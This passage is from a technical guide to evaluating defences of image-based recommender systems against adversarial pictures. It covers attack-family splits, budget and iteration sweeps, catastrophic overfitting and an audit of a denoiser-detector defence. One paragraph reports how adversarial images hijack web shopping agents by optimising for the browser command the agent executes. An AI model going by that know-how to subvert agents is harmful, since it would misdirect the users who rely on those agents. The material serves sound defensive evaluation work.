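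| Iterations | PGD with 200 iterations after training with 10 | Same attack, longer search |
| Budget | ε = 16 after training up to 8 | Same attack, larger changes |
| Model | PGD images computed on another extractor | Same attack, by someone without the shop's model |
| Method, same kind of change | PGD after FGSM | Same kind of change, better search |
| Objective | Promoting one item after training on spoiled lists | Same kind of change, different aim |
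| Method, new kind of change | Warping or captions after pixel noise | New family |

For shopping agents, the counterpart of new items is new shop pages, which Lin and colleagues hold out in their test of a purifier.

An *attack family* is a group of attacks that share an objective and a way of changing the image. By this definition, changing the objective alone creates a new family. But a purifier that removes pixel noise may work regardless of the attack's objective, so an evaluator who has changed only the objective should say so.

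The word "unseen" doesn't distinguish between these cases, and even a formal definition doesn't settle them. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model narrowly, as the set N(x) of pictures that an attacker may submit in place of a clean picture x. An attacker is *unforeseen* if the set allowed at test time contains every picture allowed in training, plus others. By this definition a larger budget counts as unforeseen, since every picture within ε = 8 is also within ε = 16. Testing with PGD after training with FGSM at the same budget doesn't count, because both methods search the same set. After training on pixel noise, an attacker who can only warp images doesn't count either, because warping can't produce most pixel noise. The test attacker would have to be able to do both, which is realistic because a seller who learns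 to warp photos can still add noise to them. The attacks used in training therefore belong in the final test alongside the new ones.

It also helps to change one thing at a time. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) tested an extractor adversarially trained at ε = 4 against attacks designed to make it assign items to a more popular category. One was C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small change that fools the network instead of using up a fixed budget.

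| Attack success | FGSM | PGD | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Men, ordinary extractor | 65% | 97% | 89% |
| Amazon Men, adversarially trained | 18% | 18% | 48% |
| Tradesy (second-hand goods), ordinary extractor | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Tradesy, adversarially trained | 43% | 43% | 80% |

The training clearly helped less against C&W. But C&W used a different loss from FGSM and PGD, was not held to the training budget as they were, and ran for up to 1,000 iterations, compared with 10 for PGD. We can't tell from these results which difference mattered. Running PGD for 1,000 iterations at ε = 4 would have isolated the effect of the number of iterations.

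Changing the model can also mislead in the other direction, because a defence tested only on images computed on another model may get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed without it. Merra also used images computed on a standard extractor to attack DVBPR, an undefended recommender that trains its own image network. C&W increased the attacked category's presence in the top 20 by 16% on Amazon Women but reduced it by 8% on Amazon Men.

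### The procedure

1. Group the attacks into families by objective and by way of changing the image. FGSM and PGD belong together if they raise the same quantity.
2. Run every attack on the undefended system, and strengthen or drop those that do little.
3. Assign whole families to training, validation and test, and write the assignment down before training starts. Split the items too, keeping all pictures of an item in one set.
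4. Train on the training families. Choose every setting on the validation families: the stopping epoch, the weights in the loss, the number of purification steps, the detector's threshold. Tune rival defences the same way.
5. Freeze the defence, run the test attacks once, and report each family separately.

Merra and colleagues divided the relative change in the promoted items' hit rate with AiD by the change without it, so 0 means full protection and 1 means none. The ratios were 0.09 and 0.08 on Amazon Men, and 1.12 and 3.33 on Pinterest. Merra and colleagues point out that the attacks had little effect on Pinterest to begin with. The Pinterest ratios therefore divide by a tiny change, and are weak evidence that AiD made matters worse.

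The last step allows only one evaluation on the test families. If a bad result leads the developer to change the defence, those families have become validation families, and the developer needs new test families to support the next claim. The evaluator usually has to withhold the attack's code and settings rather than a fixed set of images, because adversarial training changes the model and each version must be tested on attack images newly computed against it.

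If both items and attacks are split, the evaluator can also test old attacks on new items and new attacks on old items. These two runs can help explain why a defence does badly when new attacks are used on new items. If it does well in the first run and badly in the second, the new attacks are the problem. Without these runs, the evaluator couldn't rule out that the defence failed because the test items were unusual.

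### An early protocol for unseen attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues built a similar test for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They trained 48 networks against eight attacks on 100 classes of the photo collection ImageNet. Three of the attacks add pixel noise and differ in how they limit it. L∞ caps the largest change to any value, as ε does here, L2 caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, and L1 caps the sum of absolute changes. Elastic warps the image. JPEG alters the frequency values that JPEG files use to store an image. Fog, Snow and Gabor cover the image with fog, snowflakes and patterned noise, respectively.

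A defender may train on L∞ or L2 attacks, but the other six attacks are for testing only. Training attacks ran for 10 steps (30 for Elastic) and test attacks ran for 200, so even an attack seen in training had more iterations at test time.

Attacks differ in difficulty, so Kang and colleagues scale each score by what training on that very attack could have achieved:

UAR(A) = 100 · Σ Acc(A, ε_k) / Σ ATA(A, ε_k)

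- A is the test attack and ε_1 to ε_6 are six budgets chosen for it.
- Acc is the defended network's accuracy under A at that budget.
- ATA is the best accuracy that they reached by adversarial training on A itself.

The mUAR is the average UAR over the six test attacks. An mUAR of 50 means that a network is about half as accurate under these attacks as it would be if it had been trained on them.

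An undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0, and the best network trained on L2 reached 50.7. The highest UAR for each single attack was above 80 and often above 90. The gap between 50.7 and those figures is roughly the robustness lost by not training on the attack being tested. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computing time and raised the mUAR only to 50.9, so a second kind of pixel noise added almost nothing. This matters to an evaluator deciding how many attack families to use for training.

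The 2019 protocol set no attacks aside for validation. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added some when they rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (a 2023 version is called *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*) around nineteen attacks. Eight are reserved for the test and may not be used by defenders, who can tune a defence's settings on the other eleven.

Their results also show that success against new attack families doesn't imply success against old ones. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, averaged 19.2% accuracy over the eight test attacks, compared with 10.0% for ResNet-50, an older network trained on L∞ noise. But against ordinary PGD at ε = 4, ConvNeXt-V2-large had 0.0% accuracy and the trained ResNet-50 had 38.9%.

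### Which attacks to validate on

Validation can use the training attacks on new images, or attacks that the defence wasn't trained on. Kang and colleagues trained networks on L∞ noise at six budgets, and their scores show which network would have been selected under each option.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR, six unseen attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
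| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Validating on L∞, the training attack, selects the network with budget 16, which scores 37.5 on the unseen attacks. Validating on L2, which is neither the training attack nor one of the six in the test, selects the network with budget 4. That network scores 42.3, the best available, and its clean accuracy is 9.4 points higher than that of the budget-16 network. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that at large budgets, training fits L∞ noise ever more closely at the expense of everything else. Validating on L∞ favours the networks that fit this noise most closely.

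The advantage isn't universal. Among the networks trained on L2, validating on L2 selects the best one, with an mUAR of 50.7. Validating on L∞ selects one with an mUAR of 50.5 and clean accuracy 8.5 points lower. These networks are classifiers, and the selection here uses the published test scores, so the effect sizes may not carry over to recommenders.

The choice of validation attacks should depend on the claim being tested. For a claim that a defence works against the same attacks on new images, the training attacks are the right ones to validate on. For a claim about new attack families, a separate validation family is the better choice, provided that the defence also meets a minimum level of protection against the training attacks and a limit on lost performance on clean images. The final test can then no longer include the validation family. The developer may add that family to the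 training set for a last run with the chosen settings, since the test families remain untouched, but the best stopping epoch may have changed.

### One fixed split, or each family in turn

A fixed split requires training only one defence, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. But the result may depend on which attack families are in the test set. Kaufmann and colleagues give the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks under each of their eight test attacks. Among these, Wood overlays wavy rings, Glitch shifts colours in horizontal bands, Pixel makes parts of the image blocky and Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.

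| Test attack | Trained on L∞ | Trained on L2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Wood | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Snow | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Glitch | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Elastic | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Pixel | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Gabor | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average of all eight | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Average without JPEG | 10.4% | 10.2% |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, based on the overall averages. For this pair of networks, its whole advantage comes from one attack, JPEG. If JPEG had been among the eleven tuning attacks, L∞ training would have come out slightly ahead.

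Leaving out each family in turn reveals such dependence. With five families, the evaluator builds the defence five times, each time reserving one family for the test and another for validation, and training on the remaining three. The evaluator has to choose the settings again in every round, because settings chosen using all five families contain information about the one left out.

An extra run with every attack family in the training set shows how much a defence depends on having seen an attack before. If it stops 85% of warping attacks when it has trained on warping and 30% when it hasn't, that training accounts for 55 percentage points.

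Holding out each of the five attack families in turn multiplies the training time, and each score belongs to a slightly different defence, none of which is necessarily the one the shop will run. If a developer improves the design after studying the five results, none of the five families can still serve as an unseen attack. A sensible compromise is to rotate families during development and reserve an additional one for the final test. Purifiers that need no attacked images for training take less computation to test this way, since only their settings have to be chosen again for each rotation.

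### A grid of 30 attacks

Suppose an evaluator has FGSM at three budgets, and PGD, Elastic and Gabor at three budgets and three iteration counts each. That makes 3 + 27 = 30 cells. All the attacks try to raise one item's score. For FGSM and PGD, the budgets are ε = 4, 8 and 16. Elastic and Gabor have budgets in other units, so the columns say only low, medium and high. (Choosing comparable values is a matter for the section on budgets and iterations.)

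| Attack | Iterations | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 1 | trained | trained | held out, same family |
| PGD | 10 | trained | trained | held out, same family |
| PGD | 50 | trained | trained | held out, same family |
| PGD | 200 | held out, same family | held out, same family | held out, same family |
| Elastic | 10 | validation | validation | validation |
| Elastic | 50 | validation | validation | validation |
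| Elastic | 200 | validation | validation | validation |
| Gabor | 10 | held out, new family | held out, new family | held out, new family |
| Gabor | 50 | held out, new family | held out, new family | held out, new family |
| Gabor | 200 | held out, new family | held out, new family | held out, new family |

Six cells are for training, nine for validation and fifteen for testing. The test cells support different claims. PGD with 200 iterations at ε = 4 or 8 tests a longer search. The high-budget cells for FGSM, and for PGD with 10 or 50 iterations, test larger changes. PGD with 200 iterations at ε = 16 tests both at once, so a failure there is hard to attribute to either. Only the nine Gabor cells test a new attack family, and all nine are settings of that one family.

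Averaging over all the held-out cells would hide differences between attack families. Suppose a defence stops 90% of attacks in each of the six pixel-noise cells and 20% in each of the nine Gabor cells. The average is 48%, which describes neither family. If the evaluator had run Gabor at only one setting, the average would be 80%. Averaging within each family first, and reporting the family results side by side, prevents the choice of how many settings to run from shifting the result in this way.

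### How test attacks leak into the defence

The most obvious form of data leakage is choosing a detector's threshold using the test attacks. For example, a hypothetical detector might give each image a suspicion score between 0 and 1 and flag every image that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Chosen on | Clean images flagged | Validation attacks flagged | Test attacks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
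| 0.80 | Validation attacks | 1% | 95% | 60% |
| 0.55 | Test attacks | 6% | 99% | 93% |

The result to report for the new family is 60%, because reaching 93% requires knowing how attacks from that family score, which the shop won't know in advance. The lower threshold would also flag six times as many clean images. Reporting the best accuracy over all possible thresholds leaks the same information, though less obviously. One way to avoid this is to set the threshold on clean images alone. UAPD does something similar in a component that detects fake users, setting the threshold to include at least 95% of the normal profiles in the validation set.

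Test attacks can also leak into a purifier's settings. The UAPD paper reports a sweep of eight purification step counts, from 20 to 100, against PGD at ε = 8 on H&M fashion data. Protection peaked between 30 and 40 steps. The main test used 36 steps with the same attack, data and recommender, and the paper names no separate validation attack. In that test, UAPD kept HR@10 at 17.17%, compared with 14.67% for the best rival and 18.41% for the undefended system without an attack. The leak probably did little harm, because the peak was broad and UAPD scored nearly the same under FGSM and C&W, which the sweep didn't use.

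The paper's claim that UAPD handles unknown attacks is a larger problem. UAPD's training images come from a single gradient step on the pixels, and FGSM, PGD and C&W also use gradients to compute pixel noise. The argument for the claim is that a diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to mask any perturbation. This is true only of small perturbations, so the argument doesn't extend to a caption or a sticker.

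Counting PGD as a new attack after FGSM training is a related mistake. At the same budget, PGD only searches the same set of images more thoroughly, so passing the test doesn't show protection against a new family of attacks. The test is still well worth running, because a model trained on FGSM can fail it. The same caution applies to Yin and colleagues' training mix of FGSM and PGD images, which is audited later.

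A stronger setting of an attack used in training can also be mistaken for an unseen attack. Merra and colleagues tested AiD against "stronger and stronger" attacks by running the insider attack at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 with 1, 4 and 8 iterations. For VBPR on one of the Amazon datasets, the prediction shift stayed below 1 at every setting with AiD, but rose from about 1 to more than 3 without it. These attacks are stronger than the one in the main test, but they stay within the range AiD was trained on, since the training images had budgets up to 16 and the same three iteration counts. Kang and colleagues drew a random budget between zero and the maximum for each training batch, so their networks were also trained on the whole range below the stated budget. An evaluator needs to know the full range used in training, not just the number in the defence's name, before calling a setting new.

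If a developer builds a detector on a public extractor that somebody else trained against an attack such as PGD, that attack belongs to the training families, even if the developer never ran it.

Some leaks are simple coding mistakes. AiD's printed algorithm sums the validation loss over the training images. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a proper validation set, but anyone who implemented the algorithm as printed would choose the stopping epoch using training data.

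## Varying the perturbation budget and the number of iterations

The grid in the last section covered each attack at several budgets and iteration counts. The budget is how much the attacker can alter an image, so an evaluator varies it and reports results for the whole range. The number of iterations only determines how thoroughly the evaluator searches for the worst image within that budget, so it should be high enough that raising it further doesn't change the results.

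### The budget curve

To draw a budget curve, the evaluator attacks the same items at a series of budgets, computing new attack images for each, and plots the harm against ε. For pixel noise, a doubling series from 1 to 128, plus 0 and 255, covers the range with few runs. The evaluator also plots the undefended system on the same axes. In this invented example, the harm is the promoted item's hit rate.

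| ε | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 45% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 62% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 255 | 70% | 69% | 0.9% |

Suppose a hit rate of 5% counts as failure under the threat model. The undefended system fails between ε = 4 and ε = 8, and defence A fails between 8 and 16, so the seller needs roughly twice the budget against A. A test at ε = 8 alone would have made A and B look equally good. A test at ε = 2 would have shown almost nothing, since the attack barely works there even without a defence.

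The low end of the curve can mislead in tests of shopping agents too. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacks on vision-language models almost never succeeded at ε = 4 and succeeded much more often at ε = 16. Any defence would look good at ε = 4. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), which attacks agents on retail pages at budgets of 8, 16 and 32, success rose far more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32. (Yin and colleagues also vary the budget, in tests audited in the next section.)

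An attack should succeed at very large budgets. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that no classifier can do better than guessing once ε reaches half the pixel range, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) shows the expected decline for an adversarially trained classifier, whose accuracy falls from 43.65% at ε = 8 to 10.70% at 16, 0.49% at 32 and zero at 64.

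A recommender doesn't have such a simple endpoint. A promoted item will rarely reach every user's list, because tastes differ, and in an untargeted attack the purchase information in γ_i can preserve part of the ranking even if every picture is grey. But the evaluator can set a minimum hit rate for a promotion attack at ε = 255, where the seller may upload any picture, including another product's. The evaluator gives the item the pictures of, for example, 1,000 other products in turn and records the best hit rate. If an attack at ε = 255 does worse than this, its search has failed, whatever the defence.

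Defence B would pass this check only if an attacker also gained nothing from borrowed pictures, which would mean that the recommender had almost stopped using pictures. It is more likely that the attack on B is broken.

Budgets far above 16 are mainly useful for this check, since shoppers would notice the change. Zhang and colleagues found that even at ε = 8, the noise was barely noticeable in some pictures and apparent in others.

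One way to set comparable low, medium and high budgets for warping and patterned noise is to choose budgets at which each attack does the same harm to the undefended system, for example hit rates of 5%, 20% and 50%. Attacks that do equal harm may not be equally visible, so someone should also check the images by eye.

### Step size and number of iterations

An attack can use its whole budget only if it can reach the edge of the allowed pixel range. When PGD starts from the clean image, the number of steps times the step size must be at least ε. From a random starting point it may need to be 2ε, because a pixel value can start at one edge when the best value is at the other. Qian used 100 steps of size 2, a reach of 200, which is more than enough for the budgets of 4, 8 and 16 in those tests. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tried three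 steps of size 2 at ε = 8, a reach of only 6, which can't reach the edge.

An evaluator can raise the budget without noticing that the attack is unable to use all of it. Ten steps of size 1 are enough to reach ε = 8. If the evaluator keeps these settings and raises ε to 16 and then 32, the attack still can't change a pixel value by more than 10, and the curve flattens because of the settings rather than the defence. The step size should therefore grow with the budget. With T steps, a step size of 2.5ε/T makes the steps add up to 2.5ε at every budget.

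Even when an attack can reach the limit of its perturbation budget, it may need more iterations to find a strong perturbation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting attack success against the number of iterations until the curve levels off, then doubling the iterations to check that it stays level. As a rough guide, full-access attacks on image classifiers at ε = 8 converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1. But Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on vision-language models kept improving up to about 10,000 steps, so an evaluator can't copy the number from another system.

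Copying the number of iterations from the undefended version of the same system is also risky. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) perturbed the learned user and item vectors of a recommender that uses no images. This is a stress test of the model that no seller could carry out, but it is one of the few convergence studies on recommenders. They measured NDCG@10 on music data, at a fixed budget of 0.5, for an ordinary recommender and for AMF, a version trained on one-step perturbations.

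| Attack | Ordinary recommender | AMF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.2033 | 0.2421 |
| One step (FGSM) | 0.1216 | 0.2147 |
| PGD, 20 iterations | | 0.1448 |
| PGD, 25 iterations | 0.0080 | |
| PGD, 30 iterations | | 0.1154 |
| PGD, 40 iterations | 0.0060 | |
| PGD, 50 iterations | 0.0051 | 0.1106 |

The curve for the ordinary recommender starts to flatten at about 25 iterations, where its lists are about as bad as random ones. Anelli and colleagues therefore used 25 iterations for their budget sweep on both models. But against AMF, the attack was still getting much more effective between 20 and 30 iterations. It probably kept improving after 50, since the average over all the iteration counts they tried was 0.1030, lower than the value at 50. This means the sweep makes AMF look somewhat stronger than it is. Even so, on both models, 25 iterations with a budget of about 0.1 did as much damage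 as FGSM with a budget of 0.5.

The doubling test doesn't apply to attacks without a projection, such as the one by Cohen and colleagues. That attack's success rose steadily with the number of steps, but more steps also allowed a larger total change to the image, so the result shows the effect of increasing the budget. An evaluator should limit the total change first and then check convergence within that limit.

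When an attack hasn't converged, choosing a shorter target may work better than adding steps. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* compares two objectives for the same image attack. One is to make the agent produce a complete answer, averaging 88 tokens, and the other is to make it produce only the command that the browser will execute, averaging 9.5 tokens. With the long target, the attack failed to converge within 1,500 rounds of optimisation on all four agents, and its mean success rate was 70.4%. With the short target, it converged after 441 rounds on average and succeeded 91.9% of the time.

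### Signs that the attack is weak

Some defences stop gradient attacks only by making the gradient useless. The harmful pictures still exist, and a better search would find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists symptoms of this problem. An evaluator who has run the sweeps above can check for two of them, along with the effect of restarts, at little extra cost:

- Many steps do no better than one. A working PGD attack should beat FGSM. For the classifier with the healthy budget curve, one step left 76.31% accuracy and 20 steps left 43.65%.
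- A larger budget does less harm. A larger budget only adds pictures to choose from, so the worst one can't become milder.
- Restarts change the result. If PGD finds much worse pictures from some random starting points than from others, a single start is not enough. The evaluator should use at least ten and keep the most harmful picture for each item.

In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), for example, restarts made almost no difference. Going from one start to ten lowered the classifier's accuracy from 43.46% to 43.43% at ε = 2, and from 30.28% to 30.18% at ε = 4.

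An exception to the comparison with one step is an attack that perturbs VBPR's item features directly. VBPR's score is linear in those features, so a single step finds nearly the best direction and PGD can gain little more. The exception doesn't cover pixel attacks, which have to go through the extractor.

An attack can be weak without showing any of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that injects random noise into a network. The defence had none of the symptoms on the 2018 list, yet it failed once the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) offer six automatic indicators that a gradient search has gone wrong, and they tested these indicators on more than 15 models.

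A defence can pass the doubling test and still be weaker than it looks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A network trained with one of them, SSAT, had 52.4% accuracy under 10 iterations of PGD, 51.7% under 20 and 51.5% under 50, so PGD had converged. But AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of different attacks, reduced accuracy to 38.3%, 13 points below the PGD result. AutoAttack is made for classifiers, so an evaluator of a recommender needs a different second attack, such as a gradient-free search or PGD with another objective. Testing a purifier also requires attacks computed through it, which a later section covers.

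### Catastrophic overfitting

Testing with FGSM alone is most dangerous when the defence was trained on one-step attacks. Such training can lead to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the model continues to resist FGSM during training but its resistance to PGD suddenly collapses, often to zero. Wong and colleagues, who introduced the name, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks at ε = 8, varying only the step's starting point and size, and tested them using PGD with 50 iterations and ten restarts.

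| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point within the budget | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point within the budget | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point within the budget | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

In both failed versions, the training attack almost always moves a pixel value to the edge of the budget. A step of 8 from the clean image lands exactly on the edge. A step of 16 from a random point always reaches or overshoots it, and the projection then brings any overshoot back to the edge. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network never learned to handle smaller changes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) gives the related explanation that a single step restricts the directions of the perturbations, while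 PGD supplies a wider variety.

One-step training is appealing because it is fast. In the same experiments, it took 12 minutes, while training on seven-step PGD took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% accuracy under attack.

Pan closely tracked a collapse in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network continued to resist FGSM. In a rerun with more frequent checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, and the training loss hardly changed even though the weights did. Accuracy under the three-step attack, which can't reach the edge of the budget, rose to 86%. A developer who watched only the training loss, FGSM and a very short PGD run would have thought the training was going well.

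Running ten-step PGD on validation images after every epoch catches such a collapse. Pan used this check to trigger a repair that resets the weights to a running average of their recent values. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's training method collapsed without the repair, and none collapsed with it.

Other remedies change the training attack. *SORA* (2026) groups them by strategy, such as adding random noise to the attack or adapting the step size during training. One of them, the one-step method LIET, reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's tests. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49%, but LIET took 37% as long.

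Another one-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. Under 50-step PGD, ELLE still averaged 47.2%. A single run can miss a collapse, so the evaluator should train a one-step defence several times. The evaluator should also report each run, because an average can obscure a collapse.

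The training budget matters too. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) studies networks already trained on other images, as most recommenders' extractors are. Two ways of fine-tuning such a network with FGSM were stable up to ε = 12, but one collapsed at ε = 16. An ordinary network trained from scratch on the same photographs collapsed at ε = 8. A PGD test of a defence trained at one budget is therefore weak evidence about the same defence trained at a larger one.

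Collapse also depends on how the attack measures its budget. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, found it common when the budget caps each pixel value and much rarer when it caps the total length of the perturbation. Defences that perturb a recommender's features usually cap the total length. AMF, one such defence, didn't collapse. Averaged over iteration counts, PGD reduced its NDCG@10 by about 58%, compared with 95% for the ordinary recommender. But testing with FGSM alone had shown a loss of only 11%.

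### UAT-MC and its grid of budgets

UAT-MC, the defence by Xian and colleagues, also trains on one-step perturbations. Its procedure is much like AMR's, except that it perturbs text features as well as image features, and its step increases the sum of the BPR loss and α times the cosine similarity between the image and text gradients.

The similarity term is included because the best change to an item's picture and the best change to its text often appeal to different users, which weakens a combined attack. A seller could promote any item, so the defence perturbs all items during training. The budget ε is 10% of the length of the item's feature vector.

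Xian and colleagues tested UAT-MC on VBPR and on MMGCN, a recommender that passes features through a graph of users and items. They used Amazon data on baby products, sports products and clothing. In each case they tried to promote 100 items, one at a time, each with only five recorded interactions. Their PGD attack takes ten steps of 1.25ε/10, so it can move at most 1.25ε in total. It would need eight of the ten steps to reach the limit of ε in a straight line, which leaves little room for changes of direction.

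The table shows the relative gain in hit rate when the attacks also use the similarity term.

| | FGSM, undefended | FGSM, UAT-MC | PGD, undefended | PGD, UAT-MC | Recall@10 lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VBPR, Baby | 486% | 144% | 521% | 149% | 5% |
| VBPR, Sports | 25,877% | 10% | 28,610% | 10% | 13% |
| VBPR, Clothing | 3,682% | 27% | 3,839% | 28% | 13% |
| MMGCN, Baby | 181% | 7% | 450% | 9% | 17% |
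| MMGCN, Sports | 1,033% | 8% | 2,353% | 19% | 18% |
| MMGCN, Clothing | 13,671% | 34% | 64,715% | 122% | 8% |

UAT-MC greatly reduced the gain in all six cases, though on VBPR with baby products the promoted items' hit rate still more than doubled. It also noticeably lowered recommendation accuracy, with Recall@10 falling by 5% to 18% and NDCG@10 by 6% to 16%.

With UAT-MC, switching from FGSM to PGD raises the gain only from 144% to 149% for VBPR on baby products, but from 34% to 122% for MMGCN on clothing. This difference probably comes from the recommenders rather than from early catastrophic overfitting, because the undefended models show the same pattern. For MMGCN on clothing, PGD's gain is 4.7 times FGSM's without a defence and 3.6 times with UAT-MC. One step is nearly enough against VBPR, whereas MMGCN's gradient changes direction over the iterations.

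The two cases rank in a different order by hit rate, with VBPR on baby products by far the weaker result, although the relative gains under PGD are similar. With UAT-MC, PGD put the average clothing item into the lists of about 13 of MMGCN's 39,387 users, compared with about 3,600 without the defence. It put the average baby product into the lists of about 300 of VBPR's 19,445 users, compared with about 806 without the defence.

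Xian and colleagues also trained UAT-MC at budgets of 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10% and attacked each version at the same four budgets. Each row shows the relative gains for one version of the model in the two cases, again with the similarity term in the attack.

| Training budget | VBPR, Baby: attack at 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% | MMGCN, Clothing: attack at 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
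| Undefended | 55% | 148% | 292% | 486% | 1,091% | 6,599% | 12,292% | 13,671% |
| 2.5% | 49% | 139% | 270% | 456% | 132% | 263% | 328% | 341% |
| 5% | 43% | 122% | 243% | 413% | 47% | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| 7.5% | 29% | 74% | 143% | 233% | 32% | 55% | 57% | 64% |
| 10% | 19% | 48% | 90% | 144% | 23% | 27% | 30% | 34% |

Training at a given budget does not make the model safe from attacks up to that budget. VBPR trained at 5% and attacked at 5% still allowed a gain of 122%, hardly better than the 148% without a defence. Training at 10% reduced this to 48%. Training at even the smallest budget helped MMGCN much more, cutting the gain under the largest attack from 13,671% to 341%.

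The whole grid uses FGSM, and some of its curves show that FGSM is too weak for MMGCN. On clothing, the gain on undefended MMGCN levels off between 7.5% and 10%, as though the attack had reached its limit, but PGD at 10% gains almost five times as much. On sports products, the gain on a version trained at 2.5% without the similarity term rises from 30% to 49% and 51%, then drops to 45% at the largest attack budget, which is one of the warning signs. With the term, the gain rises throughout, from 32% to 56%, so the drop came from the attack rather than the model's strength.

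The main results also probably contain a copying error for MMGCN on sports products. They give a gain of 0.00% under FGSM without the similarity term, but the grid gives 6.38% for the same attack. The grid's 0.00% is for an attack at 2.5%.

PGD results cover only attacks at 10% on the undefended models and those trained at 10%, so the grid doesn't show whether versions trained at smaller budgets hold up against PGD. No attack exceeds 10%, so the curves stop before the strongest version fails. Xian and colleagues also had a stronger attack available. They found that FGSM gained considerably more on undefended VBPR when it concentrated on the users who responded most to changes in one kind of feature, but their tests of UAT-MC use the general objective.

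A modest extension would fill most of these gaps. It would consist of running PGD with 10, 50 and 200 iterations and several restarts against the version trained at each budget, and attacking the version trained at 10% with budgets of 20% and 40%.

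## A worked audit: a denoiser and detector trained on FGSM and PGD

An evaluator can apply the same questions to the defence that Yin and colleagues published in *ACM Transactions on Management Information Systems* in September 2025. The defence combines a denoiser with a detector, and they tested it against attacks that differ in method, budget and objective. The conclusions each test supports depend on the images used to train the component being tested, so the coverage may be narrower than the variety of attacks suggests.

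### The denoiser

The denoiser T turns an item image into a cleaned image of the same size, 224 by 224 pixels. Most of it consists of nine residual blocks. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its input, which suits a task where most of the picture should stay the same. A transformer block then combines information from distant parts of the picture. Yin and colleagues added it because FGSM and PGD make local changes, which the rest of the picture may help to undo. This is a reason to expect help against pixel noise, but not against a caption or a sticker.

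Two losses compare the denoised image x̂ with the clean original x:

L_pix = Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

L_perc = Σ_l Σ ‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(x̂)‖

The first compares pixels, and the second compares the features φ_l that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, computes at three of its intermediate layers l. Pixel loss alone tends to blur the picture slightly, and the feature loss helps keep the detail.

ResNet-50 is also the feature extractor in their VBPR system, so the denoiser learns to restore the image information this extractor uses. A shop with a different extractor would have to retest the denoiser.

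In some tests, a random step after the denoiser shrinks the image to a random size between 212 and 224 pixels, then pads it with zeros at a random position to restore the full size. There are only 819 combinations of size and position. Yin and colleagues switched this step off during training because it did not help there.

### The detector

The detector compares an image with its denoised version. If the two differ in the right way, the image probably contains an attack.

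A network f first turns each image into a vector, using another ResNet-50 that outputs 2,048 numbers and two small layers that reduce them to 128. The description of the experiments gives the output length as 2,048, so the tested detector may have skipped the reduction. Yin and colleagues train f by *contrastive learning*, which moves the vectors of similar images closer together and those of dissimilar images further apart.

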